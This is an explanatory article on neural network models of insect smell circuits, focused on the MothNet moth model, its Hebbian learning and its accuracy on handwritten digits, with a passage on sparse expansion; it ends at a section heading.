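# Neural networks that reproduce biological circuits, and what they show about learned representations

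## The insect smell circuit and what it means to reproduce it

An artificial neural network is a computer program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another through weighted connections. Nerve cells inspired the idea, but most networks don't resemble any particular brain. A smaller body of research reproduces specific biological circuits. A circuit is a set of connected neurons that together carry out an identifiable function. Most examples come from insects, including the smell pathway of moths and fruit flies, the fly's motion vision, and the neurons a fly uses to keep track of its heading. Some researchers build these networks to explain the animal, and others to improve machine learning. Their work also raises the question of how much we can learn about the way trained networks in general represent and process their inputs when one matches a circuit that biologists understand.

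### One odour, from antenna to behaviour

The giant sphinx moth *Manduca sexta* feeds at night from jimsonweed flowers. These flowers give off more than 60 odorants, yet a blend of three of them is enough to start a moth feeding, according to the review *The neural bases of host plant selection in a Neuroecology framework* (Reisenman and Riffell, 2015). The attraction is innate, but the moths also readily learn to feed from other flowers by their smell.

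Receptor neurons in the antennae detect odorants first. In the fruit fly, and probably in all insects, most types of receptor neuron carry a single kind of receptor protein, and all the neurons with the same protein send their fibres to the same glomerulus. The glomeruli are several dozen small units in the antennal lobe, the first smell-processing stage in the brain. Pooling the signals of many receptor neurons averages out the noise in each. Delahunt, Riffell and Kutz (2018), in *Biological Mechanisms for Learning*, built a computer model of the whole moth pathway and put the number of receptor neurons at roughly 30,000, or about 500 for each glomerulus. That total cannot cover every smell the moth detects, because *Competition-Based Model of Pheromone Component Ratio Detection in the Moth* gives about 85,700 neurons in the male antenna for the female's sex pheromone alone.

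An odour therefore enters the brain as a pattern of activity across glomeruli, and the patterns for different odours overlap. In the simulations by Delahunt and colleagues, each of four odours drove about 20 of the 60 glomeruli and shared some 14 of those 20 with other odours. Local neurons inside the antennal lobe connect the glomeruli to one another, mostly by inhibition. This lateral inhibition lets a strongly driven glomerulus dampen the activity of others, which sharpens the contrast between similar odours. It also limits strong signals while keeping weak ones detectable.

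Projection neurons carry the antennal lobe's output along two routes. One leads to the lateral horn, which handles innate responses. The other leads to the mushroom body, where the insect links odours to reward or punishment. The mushroom body contains thousands of Kenyon cells, each taking input from only a handful of projection neurons. A Kenyon cell fires when several of its inputs are active at once, but general inhibition limits the whole population, so a given odour activates only a small share of the cells. Delahunt and colleagues attributed this inhibition in the moth to the lateral horn. In the fly, it is feedback within the mushroom body and has much the same effect.

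The wiring between projection neurons and Kenyon cells looks close to random, and it differs from one fly to the next, as *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection* notes. A Kenyon cell's response therefore depends on the inputs it happened to get in that individual, so an anatomist can't look up a fixed odour for it.

A small group of output neurons receives signals from the Kenyon cells and drives behaviour. Papers on the moth call them extrinsic neurons, and papers on the fly call them mushroom body output neurons (MBONs). *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function* (Li, Lindsey and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments in which switching on individual output neurons made a fly approach or retreat.

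To learn an odour, the moth also needs a reward signal, the chemical octopamine. A single large neuron releases it over the antennal lobe and the mushroom body when sugar touches the moth's proboscis. Octopamine is a neuromodulator, a substance that changes how readily whole groups of neurons respond. In the model by Delahunt and colleagues, it also permits Hebbian learning, a local rule that strengthens a synapse when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. After training, the rewarded odour excites the output neurons more than before.

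In the fly, dopamine neurons signal both reward and punishment. Each type reaches only one or two of the output region's 15 compartments, according to *The neuronal architecture of the mushroom body provides a logic*. When dopamine arrives in a compartment while a Kenyon cell is active, the synapses from that cell onto the compartment's output neurons generally weaken rather than strengthen. Weakening can produce learning just as strengthening can. For example, if an odour has less effect on a neuron that drives retreat, the fly becomes more likely to approach the odour. Still, a model whose synapses only strengthen does not match what experimenters have measured in the fly.

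### Sizes, and why researchers favour this circuit

| | Moth (*Manduca sexta*) | Fruit fly (one hemisphere) |
|---|---|---|
| Glomeruli | about 60 | 51 |
| Projection neurons | 300 to 800 | about 150 |
| Kenyon cells | about 4,000 | about 2,000 |
| Projection neurons feeding each Kenyon cell | about 10 | about 6 |
| Output neurons | tens | 34 |

The moth's figures are less certain than the fly's. Anatomists have counted 63 to 70 glomeruli in *Manduca*, of which about 60 occur in both sexes and process plant odours. Delahunt and colleagues assumed five projection neurons per glomerulus, or 300 in total, whereas Reisenman and Riffell give about 800. Kenyon cell numbers vary widely between related species. Sjöholm, Sinakevitch and colleagues (2005), in *Organization of Kenyon cells in subdivisions of the mushroom bodies*, found about 4,000 in another moth, *Spodoptera littoralis*. The silkmoth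 has about 2,000, and *Rapid expansion and visual specialisation of learning and memory centres* estimates 11,000 to 80,000 per hemisphere in one group of butterflies. The fly's 34 output neurons belong to 21 types. Li and colleagues added 14 "atypical" types, which also receive input from outside the mushroom body.

In both insects, a few dozen channels fan out onto thousands of rarely active cells, which then converge on a few dozen outputs. The circuit is small enough to simulate on an ordinary computer, and it learns fast, since a moth needs fewer than ten exposures to learn a new odour. It is also unusually well mapped. Li and colleagues argue that a wiring map is most useful when experimenters have already switched the circuit's cells on and off and seen how behaviour changes, as they have for the fly's mushroom body. They also point out that the mushroom body's layout closely resembles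 that of the vertebrate cerebellum, so results from the fly may apply to other animals.

### From a neuron to a unit

A living neuron sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes. Most of the models in this field keep only the firing rate, the number of spikes per second, and drop the timing of individual spikes. Delahunt and colleagues wrote the rate *x* of each neuron as

τ dx/dt = −x + s(w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … )

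Each *u* is the firing rate of an upstream neuron, and each *w* is the weight of its connection, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. The function *s* is a nonlinearity, typically an S-shaped curve that stays near zero for weak input and levels off for strong input. The time constant τ sets how quickly the neuron reacts. The model also includes random noise to imitate the unsteady firing of real neurons. The paper calls its units "integrate-and-fire", which usually means a model with individual spikes, but the equation tracks a firing rate.

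Suppose a neuron has one excitatory input firing at 10 spikes per second with weight 0.5, and one inhibitory input firing at 4 spikes per second with weight −1. The weighted sum is 5 − 4 = 1. If *s* returns zero for sums below 2 and the excess over 2 otherwise, the neuron stays silent. Without the inhibition, the sum is 5 and the neuron settles at 3 spikes per second. A threshold and some inhibition are therefore enough to keep most of a population quiet.

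If the inputs hold steady, *x* stops changing and the equation reduces to x = s(w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …). This weighted sum followed by a nonlinearity is the unit of an ordinary artificial network. The artificial units in common use return graded numbers, so Rohlfs (2022), in *A descriptive analysis of olfactory sensation and memory in Drosophila*, overstates the difference when he contrasts the graded firing of real neurons with artificial units that carry "essentially binary" information. The two kinds of network differ more in how their weights are set. Ordinary training measures the error at the network's output and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, whereas a Hebbian synapse changes according to only the activity of the two neurons it connects.

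### What a connectome contains

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, usually with the number of synapses in each connection. Researchers make one by slicing or milling a brain, imaging it with an electron microscope and tracing the neurons through the images. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* describes the FlyWire consortium's map of a female fruit fly's brain, and uses "connectome" only for maps of a whole nervous system or at least a whole brain. Others, including Li and colleagues, also use the word for maps of parts of a brain. The FlyWire map contains 139,255 neurons and about 15.1 million connections, according to *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel, Yin and colleagues, 2024).

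The map shows which weights in the equation above are not zero, but it does not directly give their size or sign. People who simulate the fly brain generally assume that a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses, and infer whether it excites or inhibits from the transmitter the neuron probably releases. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* gives two reasons to doubt that strength is proportional to synapse number. The conductance of an inhibitory synapse can be ten times that of an excitatory one, and some inhibition in the fly shunts the incoming current instead of subtracting from it.

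The map contains no measurements of the nonlinearity *s*, which reflects how excitable a neuron is, or of the time constant τ. It shows where a dopamine neuron makes synapses but not when dopamine is present or what it changes in the cells it reaches. The map omits electrical synapses, which pass current directly between cells. It also lacks many chemical synapses, because the tracing linked only about 45 per cent of the receiving sites to a neuron, although it caught nearly all connections of more than nine synapses.

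A connectome also describes only one animal. Schlegel and colleagues compared the FlyWire brain with an earlier partial map of another fly and found that more than half of the connections did not appear in both. Most of these were weak, and a connection of more than ten synapses had a better than 90 per cent chance of appearing in both. One of the larger surprises was in the mushroom body, where one type of Kenyon cell was almost twice as numerous in the FlyWire brain. Each cell of that type received input from fewer odour channels, which the researchers interpret as compensation for the larger number of cells.

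### Representation and interpretability

A representation is the pattern of activity by which a network encodes an input. The jimsonweed scent has one representation in the glomeruli and another in the Kenyon cells, where a small set of active cells stands for the odour.

An arbitrary set of Kenyon cells can evidently take the place of an odour in learning, provided it is large enough. *Induction of aversive learning through thermogenetic activation of Kenyon cell ensembles* reports an experiment on flies in which some of the Kenyon cells had a channel that opens with heat. The warmth that activated those cells was paired with an electric shock. After this training, flies with about 116 such cells changed their temperature preference, but flies with about 76 did not.

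Accounts of the smell circuit differ on whether its representation of odours is learned, meaning shaped by training, or fixed. Rohlfs describes the fly's odour code as largely stable, with learning limited to the good or bad associations that the code acquires. In the moth model by Delahunt and colleagues, training changes the synapses into the Kenyon cells as well as those out of them, and afterwards more Kenyon cells respond to the rewarded odour, and do so more reliably. The moth model's representation is therefore partly learned, while a model with fixed input to the Kenyon cells learns only how to use a representation that training does not change.

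Interpretability is the study of what a trained network's internal parts represent and compute. Researchers seldom have an independent answer to check their findings against, because nobody designed those parts. When a network reproduces a circuit that biologists already understand, the biology could provide part of that answer. How much it provides depends on how the network came to resemble the animal's circuit.

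### Four meanings of "reproduce"

The most literal way to reproduce a circuit is to build it by hand from measured biology. Delahunt and colleagues modelled each stage of the moth's smell pathway, with 47 free parameters, and tuned the model until its projection neurons' firing statistics roughly matched recordings from living moths. The recordings were too few for more than a qualitative comparison, and no bulk recordings existed for the output neurons. Researchers can use a model like this to test whether the known biology, as described in the model, is sufficient for the behaviour, and to work out what would have to be true where the biology is unknown. The moth model produced a prediction that experimenters can test. It worked when octopamine acted on the receptor and local neurons, but when octopamine stimulated the Kenyon cells directly, too many of them fired, which can ruin learning.

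Other researchers borrow a single design feature from the insect. An engineer might add a large layer of rarely active units to an otherwise conventional network because the mushroom body has one. Delahunt and colleagues suggested several features to borrow, including a noisy layer followed by a sparse one that filters the noise. The aim is then to find out whether the feature helps on a particular task. A good score is weak evidence about the insect, which may have the feature for a different reason. MothNet, a model of the moth's smell circuit that learns to recognize handwritten digits, belongs partly with the hand-built models and partly with these networks.

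In convergence, by contrast, the biological feature emerges during training without the designers building it in. They choose a task, a set of building blocks and a training method. For example, a network trained to classify odours sorts its connections into groups that resemble glomeruli. Such a result can help explain why the animal has its design by showing whether the task favours that feature under the constraints the designers imposed. The evidence is weaker the more those constraints already favoured the feature.

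Finally, a connectome-constrained network keeps the measured wiring fixed and sets the unmeasured quantities by training or assumption. Researchers use such networks to test whether wiring and a task together are enough to determine what each neuron does. The main example is flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's motion vision. Schlegel and colleagues note that it covers large parts of the visual system with just 734 free parameters, a number kept low by using the connectome's cell types. Because the wiring ties each unit to an identified cell type, experimenters can compare the model's predictions for each type with recordings from living flies.

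## MothNet: a model of the moth's smell circuit that learns digits

MothNet is a computer model of the smell pathway of *Manduca sexta*, from the receptor neurons to the output neurons. Delahunt (2017) described the first version in his University of Washington doctoral thesis, *Smart as a Bug*. Delahunt and colleagues published the model a year later as an account of how moths learn odours. Most earlier models of insect learning covered the mushroom body alone and left out the antennal lobe or treated it as a relay. Delahunt and Kutz (2018), in *Putting a bug in ML*, then gave the model images of handwritten digits in place of odours, and it learned from very few examples to identify most of them. They concluded that a network built like the moth's can outperform standard machine-learning methods when training data are scarce. How well that conclusion holds up depends on the method used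 to read the model's answer from its output.

### Building a moth

The model simplifies every stage of the pathway. A single receptor unit represents all the receptor neurons that feed a real glomerulus, and its noise is reduced to imitate averaging across those neurons. One signal represents the five projection neurons of each glomerulus. Delahunt and colleagues included 2,000 Kenyon cells instead of 4,000, because Kenyon cells also receive input from other senses, such as hearing, which the model ignores. They modelled the lateral horn as a constant inhibition applied equally to all Kenyon cells. They needed only one output neuron because they were testing only whether its response to a rewarded odour would grow.

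For each kind of connection in MothNet, the researchers set how many of the possible connections exist and the mean and spread of their weights, and the program drew the individual connections at random. About 85% of the possible connections from the antennal lobe to the Kenyon cells are absent. Each draw produces a "moth" with its own wiring, so testing a dozen moths can show whether a result depends on one lucky arrangement.

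Each neuron follows the rate equation from the previous section with a noise term added:

τ dx = [−x + s(w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …)] dt + dW

The term dW is a small random push, independent from one moment to the next. The program advances the neuron in steps of Δt = 10 milliseconds:

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + f(x)Δt + ε√Δt · z

Here f(x) is the rate of change without noise, z is a random number drawn from a bell curve at each step, and ε sets the strength of the noise. The same odour therefore produces a slightly different response each time, as in a living moth.

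Octopamine, the reward signal, makes a neuron more responsive to excitation and less responsive to inhibition. If *e* is a neuron's total excitatory input and *i* its total inhibitory input, its net input is

(1 + o·m)e − (1 − ½·o·m)i

where *o* is 1 during training and 0 otherwise, and *m* is the neuron's sensitivity to octopamine. Suppose *e* is 10, *i* is 6 and *m* is 0.4. The net input is 4 without octopamine and 14 − 4.8 = 9.2 with it. In the model, only receptor neurons and local neurons have this sensitivity. The Kenyon cells and output neurons still respond more strongly during training, but only because stronger signals reach them from the antennal lobe.

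Octopamine also controls when the model can learn, because the weights can change only while it is present. Biologists had not established whether octopamine must reach both the antennal lobe and the mushroom body for a moth to learn, so this rule is an assumption.

### Matching the recordings

Riffell's laboratory supplied electrode recordings from the antennal lobes of live moths. According to the preprint by Delahunt and colleagues, the experimenters secured a moth in a tube, opened its head and lowered a probe with 16 recording sites into the antennal lobe. The moth then received a puff of odour with sugar on its proboscis in eight training trials, ten minutes apart, followed by a final trial with the odour alone. In other moths, the experimenters washed octopamine directly over the antennal lobe. The calibration used 129 projection neurons recorded with an odour alone, 180 with odour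 and octopamine, and 52 in both conditions.

Resting firing rates differ by a factor of up to 40 between projection neurons, so the researchers measured each response against the neuron's own resting activity:

M = (F − μ) / σ

*F* is the firing rate during the odour, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the resting rate. A neuron with a mean resting rate of 8 spikes per second and a standard deviation of 2 scores 3 when an odour raises its rate to 14. The researchers adjusted the model until its projection neurons had a similar spread of resting rates, noisiness and odour responses to the moth's, both with and without octopamine. To do this, they had to let local neurons inhibit receptor neurons most strongly, other local neurons a third as strongly, and projection neurons a sixth as strongly. Experiments had already shown the inhibition of receptor neurons, but not the other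 two kinds, so those two are predictions about the moth.

Little data was used to calibrate the model beyond the antennal lobe. Delahunt and colleagues matched the Kenyon cells' baseline activity to published data, and the cells' behaviour under octopamine then followed from the rest of the model. The laboratory's list of recordings includes only 12 Kenyon cells, all from one moth. Most of the recordings also used a blend of five chemicals that the laboratory chose because it excited many projection neurons, so a typical odour may drive the antennal lobe less strongly than these recordings suggest.

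### How the weights change

The model's learning rule is Hebbian. The weight between neurons *a* and *b* grows in proportion to the product of their firing rates:

Δw = γ fₐ f_b

The constant γ sets the speed of growth. For the digit experiments, Delahunt and Kutz added a second rule for the synapses from Kenyon cells onto output neurons. If either neuron is silent, the weight shrinks by a fixed fraction δ of its current value:

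Δw = −δw  when fₐ f_b = 0

In a made-up example, the growth rate γ is 0.001, the decay rate δ is 0.02 and every weight starts at 0.50. A Kenyon cell fires at 4 spikes per second and the output neuron fires at 10. The weight between them grows by 0.001 × 4 × 10 = 0.04, to 0.54. A silent Kenyon cell's weight onto the same output neuron falls by 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01, to 0.49. After five such updates at the same firing rates, the first weight is 0.70 and the second is about 0.45. The output neuron now responds more to any input that activates the first cell. If octopamine raises both firing rates by half, to 6 and 15, the first update is 0.09 instead of 0.04, because the two increases multiply.

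A stronger synapse makes the output neuron fire faster, which makes the synapse's next update larger. Only a fixed maximum and a minimum of zero limit the weights. Most Kenyon cells must therefore stay silent, because a synapse from a silent cell cannot grow, however noisy the rest of the network is.

The odour model worked without the decay rule. Delahunt and colleagues trained each simulated moth on one of four odours, in one to four sessions of five puffs each, and repeated every combination 11 times. The output neuron's response to the trained odour rose far more than its response to the others. To limit runaway growth, the model had about 15 inhibitory projection neurons running to the Kenyon cells, although the moth probably has only three to six. The researchers said the extra neurons compensated for the missing decay rule.

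### From odours to digits

The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals. Each image has 784 pixels, far more than a moth has glomeruli. Delahunt and Kutz trimmed the edges, shrank the images to 12 by 12 pixels, subtracted an average image and kept the 85 most active pixels. Each pixel then drove one glomerulus, as if it were one component of an odour. The model had no information about which pixels were neighbours, so it could not use the fact that strokes are continuous.

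MothNet has 85 antennal lobe units instead of 60, and 2,550 Kenyon cells, 30 for each unit. It also has ten output neurons instead of one, each assigned to a digit. The ten begin with identical connections, and each training image changes only the synapses onto the neuron for the digit it shows. Each condition used 13 to 17 randomly wired simulated moths, usually trained on 1 to 20 images per digit.

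For comparison, Delahunt and Kutz trained four standard methods:

- Nearest neighbours labels a new image by the training images most similar to it.
- A support-vector machine separates classes with boundaries that leave as wide a margin as possible.
- An ordinary neural network, here with one hidden layer of 85 units, learns by reducing its output error.
- A convolutional network also learns from errors, but it searches for small patterns across the image.

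The first three received the same 85 pixels as MothNet, and their settings were tuned for each number of training images. The convolutional network received the full images. It was a packaged software example in which only the length of training varied, so its results are little evidence of what a specialist could have achieved with such a network.

The untrained model classified about 15% of digits correctly, compared with 10% by chance. In a typical experiment with 15 training images per digit, trained models reached 71% to 83%, averaging 76%. With fewer than ten images per digit, MothNet was well ahead of all four standard methods, and at ten it was slightly ahead. Its mean accuracy then levelled off near 75%, and the standard methods began to overtake it at between 30 and 100 images per digit. Delahunt and Kutz put the upper limit at about 85% across all the versions they tried. Standard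 methods exceed 99% on MNIST when trained on the full images and all 6,000 examples per digit.

The model mostly confused digits with similar shapes. Training the "9" neuron also increased its response to 4s and 7s, and the model often mistook a 9 for a 4. It seldom mistook a 9 for a 7, because the "7" neuron responded very differently to the two digits. The outputs together therefore contained information that the strongest output alone did not.

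### Two ways to read the answer

These results came from the more powerful of two methods for turning ten output responses into one digit. The simpler method, which Delahunt and Kutz call softmax, picks the digit whose neuron responds most strongly. The other, which they call log-likelihood, first measures how every output neuron typically responds to every digit. For a new image, it calculates a score for each candidate digit *j*:

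score(j) = Σᵢ [(Eᵢ − μᵢⱼ) / σᵢⱼ]⁴

Eᵢ is the response of output neuron *i* to the image, and μᵢⱼ and σᵢⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of that neuron's responses to digit *j*. The predicted digit is the one with the lowest score. The fourth power penalizes large deviations more heavily than the square used in an ordinary statistical likelihood.

The two methods can give different answers. In an invented example with two neurons, an image drives the "4" neuron to 12 and the "9" neuron to 11, so softmax classifies it as a 4. But suppose that 9s typically drive the two neurons to 12 and 11, while 4s drive them to 15 and 8, all with a standard deviation of 1. The second method's score is then 0 for a 9 and 3⁴ + 3⁴ = 162 for a 4, so it picks 9.

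Such a method is useful here because Hebbian growth does not put the ten neurons on a common scale, so one neuron may respond more strongly than the rest to everything. But the correction needs labelled data. Ten neurons and ten digits require 100 means and 100 standard deviations, which Delahunt and Kutz estimated from 150 labelled validation digits, 15 of each kind. With one training image per digit, the model therefore used 10 labelled images for training and another 150 for the readout, which none of the standard methods received.

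Delahunt and Kutz calculated accuracy on the same 150 digits they had used to set the averages with which the method compares each image, which tends to inflate the result. They state that accuracy on held-out digits was similar but give no figures. They acknowledge that with so few training images the log-likelihood method is "not a practical in-the-field classifier", and present it as a measure of how much information the output neurons carry.

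With softmax, MothNet beat the ordinary neural network only when trained on one image per digit, and roughly equalled it with more. The standard methods did not outperform MothNet with up to 100 images per digit. Matching an ordinary network is still an achievement for one that learns by a local rule and never calculates its error, but it is a much weaker result than the large lead reported with the other readout.

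The choice of readout matters just as much in the one-shot tests, where each class has a single training example. Delahunt and Kutz compared MothNet with published results for three methods designed for this problem. A Siamese network learns to judge whether two images belong to the same class, and a memory-augmented network stores examples in an external memory. The third method, by Woodward and Finn, learns to choose useful training examples. All three had already trained on about 24,000 images from Omniglot, a collection of characters from many alphabets with 20 examples of each, while MothNet had no such training. None of the methods in the table used the spatial arrangement of the pixels.

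| Test | Specialized methods | MothNet, softmax | MothNet, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 20 classes | Siamese 58%; memory-augmented 61% (15 classes) | 31% | 65% |
| Omniglot, 5 classes | memory-augmented 82%; Woodward and Finn 72% (two examples) | 57% | 76% |
| MNIST, 10 classes | Siamese 44% (estimate) | 47% | 72% |

The 44% in the last row is an estimate. Delahunt and Kutz took the 70% that a convolutional Siamese network achieved on ordinary MNIST and scaled it down in proportion to the Siamese method's loss on Omniglot without spatial information (70 × 58/92 ≈ 44). The claim that MothNet with a softmax readout matches specialized methods on digits depends on this estimate. On Omniglot, with the same readout, MothNet was well behind.

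The gap between MothNet's two readouts widens with the number of classes, from 19 percentage points with 5 classes to 25 with 10 and 34 with 20. Delahunt and Kutz found the difference between the two Omniglot tests hard to explain. One possibility is that the log-likelihood method estimates more statistics with more classes. With one output neuron per class, it needs 25 means for 5 classes and 400 for 20, so it relies more on the labelled validation data. But picking the strongest of 20 poorly matched neurons is also harder than picking the strongest of five, and the results do not show how much each explanation contributes.

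### Growth rate, sniffs, noise and sparsity

The best one-shot results also required faster learning than the moth's. Delahunt and Kutz compared a "natural learner", which had a biologically plausible growth rate, with a "fast learner", which had a much higher one. With the log-likelihood readout, the fast learner reached 75% accuracy after one image per digit, then stopped improving because its weights had hit their limits. The natural learner reached a slightly higher maximum accuracy but needed about 20 images per digit to do so. With the softmax readout, the two learners did equally well.

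Animals often sniff an odour several times, and showing the natural learner the same training image several times also helped it learn. Its one-shot accuracy was 35% after one presentation and more than 60% after five, but did not improve with more. Repeating a test image made no difference.

Delahunt and Kutz had expected noise in the antennal lobe to make sniffing more useful by turning repeated presentations into slightly different examples, much as engineers distort images to enlarge a small training set. They varied the noise from almost none to the upper end of the biological range, and accuracy did not change. Sniffing therefore probably works because each presentation adds another round of growth to the same synapses, as a higher growth rate would. The noise may have a use outside learning. In Delahunt's simulations of nerve injury, noisier antennal lobes preserved more of the output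 neuron's strongest responses, although they also made its signal less clear.

Accuracy did depend on the share of active Kenyon cells, and was highest when between 5% and 20% were active, or roughly 130 to 510 of the 2,550. Delahunt and Kutz trained 17 moths at each of several levels of activity and measured the "learning focus" and reliability of the output neurons. Learning focus is the distance, in standard deviations, between a neuron's responses to its own digit and to the other digits. Reliability is the mean response to a single digit divided by the standard deviation. When many Kenyon cells were active, responses were reliable, but training strengthened so many synapses that each output neuron responded strongly to every digit. When very few were active, learning stayed focused on the right digit, but the output neurons responded unreliably.

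That range includes the 5% to 15% commonly observed in living animals, which suggests that the moth faces a similar compromise. This supports the model only loosely, because the optimum is broad and the task was to recognize digits rather than odors. The comparison also covers only how sparse activity guides Hebbian growth, and in theory an animal could have other reasons to keep most of its cells silent.

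### MothNet as a feature generator

In a follow-up study, *Insect Cyborgs*, Delahunt and Kutz (2018) used MothNet as a first stage for other methods. They trained a standard classifier (nearest neighbours, a support-vector machine or a neural network) on the 85 pixels, then trained MothNet on the same images. They then retrained the classifier from scratch with MothNet's ten output responses as additional inputs, and called the combination an "insect cyborg". They repeated this 13 times for each number of training images.

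This test is cleaner than the original experiment because the second classifier learns how to weigh the ten responses from the training images, so it does not need the 150 validation digits. With more than three training images per digit, accuracy rose in nearly every case. The average improvement was 10% to 33% of the original accuracy with up to ten images per digit, and 6% to 10% with more than ten. MothNet's outputs helped even when the standard method alone was more accurate than MothNet, so they must have contained information that the method had not extracted from the pixels.

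The longer version of the paper puts the average cut in test error at 20% to 60%, while the 2019 workshop version, *Insect Cyborgs* (Delahunt and Kutz, 2019), puts it at 20% to 55%. *Insect Cyborgs* reports the largest cuts on digits, over 50%, for neural networks that were already more than 80% accurate. This is hard to reconcile with other figures in the longer version, where an ordinary network reaches 79% accuracy with 100 images per digit and MothNet's outputs raise that by a relative 6.4%, to about 84%. The error falls from 21% to about 16%, a cut of roughly a quarter.

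The results on Omniglot were less consistent. Error fell most, by about 60%, for support-vector machines, which had done poorly on their own. It fell by about 30% for neural networks, though with only moderate statistical support, and the benefit for nearest neighbours was not significant.

Delahunt and Kutz also gave the classifiers extra features from conventional sources. Principal components analysis finds the directions in which the images vary most, and projection to latent structures does the same but also uses the labels. With ten images per digit, features from these methods improved the neural network's accuracy by 1.7% and 2.8% respectively, while MothNet's improved it by 11.3%. Starting the network with weights trained on Omniglot improved it by only 0.2%. MothNet's advantage was smaller with more data. At 100 images per digit, its outputs raised the accuracy of the nearest-neighbours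 classifier by 4.7%, compared with 3.7% for the outputs of an ordinary neural network.

To find out which part of the circuit was responsible for the gain, the researchers switched off the inhibition within the antennal lobe so that the pixels passed straight through. Averaged over all methods and training sizes, the gain fell only from 5.6 to 5.0 percentage points. Most of the benefit therefore came from the Kenyon cells and the Hebbian synapses after them, but no experiment separated their contributions. A useful control would have been an equally large random layer with an ordinary trained readout. The researchers suspected that some of the gain came from combining two dissimilar learning methods, which often works better than either alone, whether or not one is based on biology.

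The follow-up also allows a rough check of the original claim. MothNet's 72% in the one-shot test used 16 labelled images of each digit, counting the validation images. Delahunt and Kutz's figures imply that an ordinary network reached about 72% with 30 images of each. Allowing for the extra labels therefore shrinks MothNet's lead but may not remove it. The check is rough because the networks differed between the studies and MothNet was scored on the same digits used to tune its readout.

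The follow-up has the same two authors as the digit experiment and uses the same model and image collections, so it is not an independent replication. Delahunt and Kutz released their code, which lets other groups repeat both studies. Earlier work by Huerta and Nowotny (2009) gives the general idea some outside support. They modelled the honeybee's mushroom body without an antennal lobe or octopamine. According to Delahunt and Kutz, that model also learned MNIST digits and passed 80% accuracy, but it needed 200 to 2,000 images per digit. They suggest that sniffing and the antennal lobe may explain why MothNet needed fewer. Switching off the antennal lobe's inhibition had only a small effect, which makes the antennal lobe a less likely explanation.

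### What the model keeps of the moth

MothNet keeps the order of the moth's processing stages, the expansion from dozens of channels to thousands of Kenyon cells, the random wiring between them and the low share of active cells. Its learning rule is local, as it must be in a real synapse. The calibration only partly carries over. The weights come from distributions fitted to moth recordings, but the input layer, which grew to 200 units for Omniglot, is larger than the moth's and receives pixels. Delahunt and Kutz note that moving the model from odours to digits may have upset the balance between the antennal lobe and the mushroom body.

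The teaching signal is even less like the animal's. In the digit experiments, each training image's label determines which of the ten output neurons may change its synapses, so the model receives the correct answer rather than a reward. The fly's dopamine neurons also act on separate compartments, but they signal reward and punishment, and no comparable signal is known to assign ten arbitrary categories to ten output neurons. The model may not need octopamine to learn digits, since Delahunt and Kutz point out that an engineer could speed up learning about as much by raising the growth rate.

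MothNet also strengthens the synapses of active Kenyon cells, whereas learning in the fly generally weakens them. MothNet's decay rule does weaken synapses, but those of silent cells rather than active ones. This difference counts against MothNet as a description of the fly's synapses but does not affect its accuracy on digits. It is less clear how much the difference counts against MothNet as a description of the moth, because Delahunt and colleagues based their Hebbian rule partly on recordings from locusts.

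Training on digits changed MothNet's readout but, unlike training on odours, hardly changed the representation in the Kenyon cells. The synapses into these cells learned so slowly that Delahunt and Kutz describe them as "essentially fixed". Apart from noise, a given image activated almost the same Kenyon cells after training as before.

We can therefore say fairly precisely what the trained network has learned. Each time the model is trained on a 3, the synapses from active Kenyon cells onto the "3" neuron grow, while those from silent cells shrink. After several examples, the weights onto that neuron form a rough template of the Kenyon cells that 3s tend to activate. The neuron then responds more strongly to a new image the more the image's active cells overlap with the template. The model has at most 25,500 of these weights, ten for each Kenyon cell, and they contain practically everything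 that training added.

MothNet's accuracy shows that a simple readout can classify digits from a random, sparse code, but not that the moth's circuit learns useful features of digits. The Kenyon cells in a trained MothNet still combine the pixels that random wiring joined before training began, so anyone searching for cells that detect loops or strokes would find only these random combinations.

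## Sparse expansion: what the middle layer of the circuit represents

MothNet learned to recognize digits although training hardly changed the random wiring into its Kenyon cells. That wiring performs what theorists call sparse expansion, which recodes an input into a much larger layer where only a small share of the units is active. The equations are nearly the same as those of the sparse autoencoder, which interpretability researchers use to find meaningful units inside language models. This similarity raises the question of whether a single Kenyon cell has a meaning too.

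### Why a larger layer helps

An output neuron can do little more than add up its weighted inputs and respond when the total is high enough, so it cannot make some distinctions. Suppose odour channels A and B each signal food when active alone, but a mixture that activates both is harmful. Any weights that make the output neuron respond to A and to B will make it respond even more to the mixture. Adding a cell that fires only when both channels are active solves the problem. With weights of 1 on A, 1 on B and −2 on the added cell, the output neuron receives a total of 1 from either odour alone and 0 from the mixture.

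The fly's Kenyon cells respond to combinations in this way. Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha (2021), in *Algorithmic insights on continual learning from fruit flies*, describe the recoding in two steps. Each cell first adds up the firing rates of its six or so odour channels, out of 50. Feedback inhibition from a single neuron, APL, then silences the 95% or so of cells with the lowest totals and leaves about 100 of the 2,000 active. In symbols,

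ψ = Θx

φᵢ = ψᵢ if ψᵢ is among the *l* largest totals, and 0 otherwise

Here *x* lists the firing rates of the channels, and Θ is a table with a 1 wherever a channel feeds a Kenyon cell and a 0 elsewhere. A cell whose six channels fire at 10, 0, 25, 5, 0 and 40 spikes per second has a total of 80. If the hundredth-highest total in the population is 95, that cell stays silent.

Expansion is useful only with the second step, the threshold, which creates new combinations of the inputs. The theoretical neuroscientist Haim Sompolinsky explained in a lecture that if 100 inputs feed 1,000 cells that merely add, the activity of those cells still varies in only 100 independent ways. With the threshold, a simple readout can compute much more. Dasgupta and Tosh (2020) proved in *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations* that a weighted sum of the sparse code can approximate any continuous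 function of the original input if the expanded layer is large enough.

Two thousand Kenyon cells are enough to distinguish many odours. In *Seemingly Redundant Modules Enhance Robust Odor Learning in Fruit Flies*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) simulated a fly circuit with this many and trained only the synapses from these cells to the output neurons. Without noise or the extra mechanisms the study later tested, the model identified 1,000 random odours with 92% accuracy and 10,000 with 75%.

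### Overlap and interference

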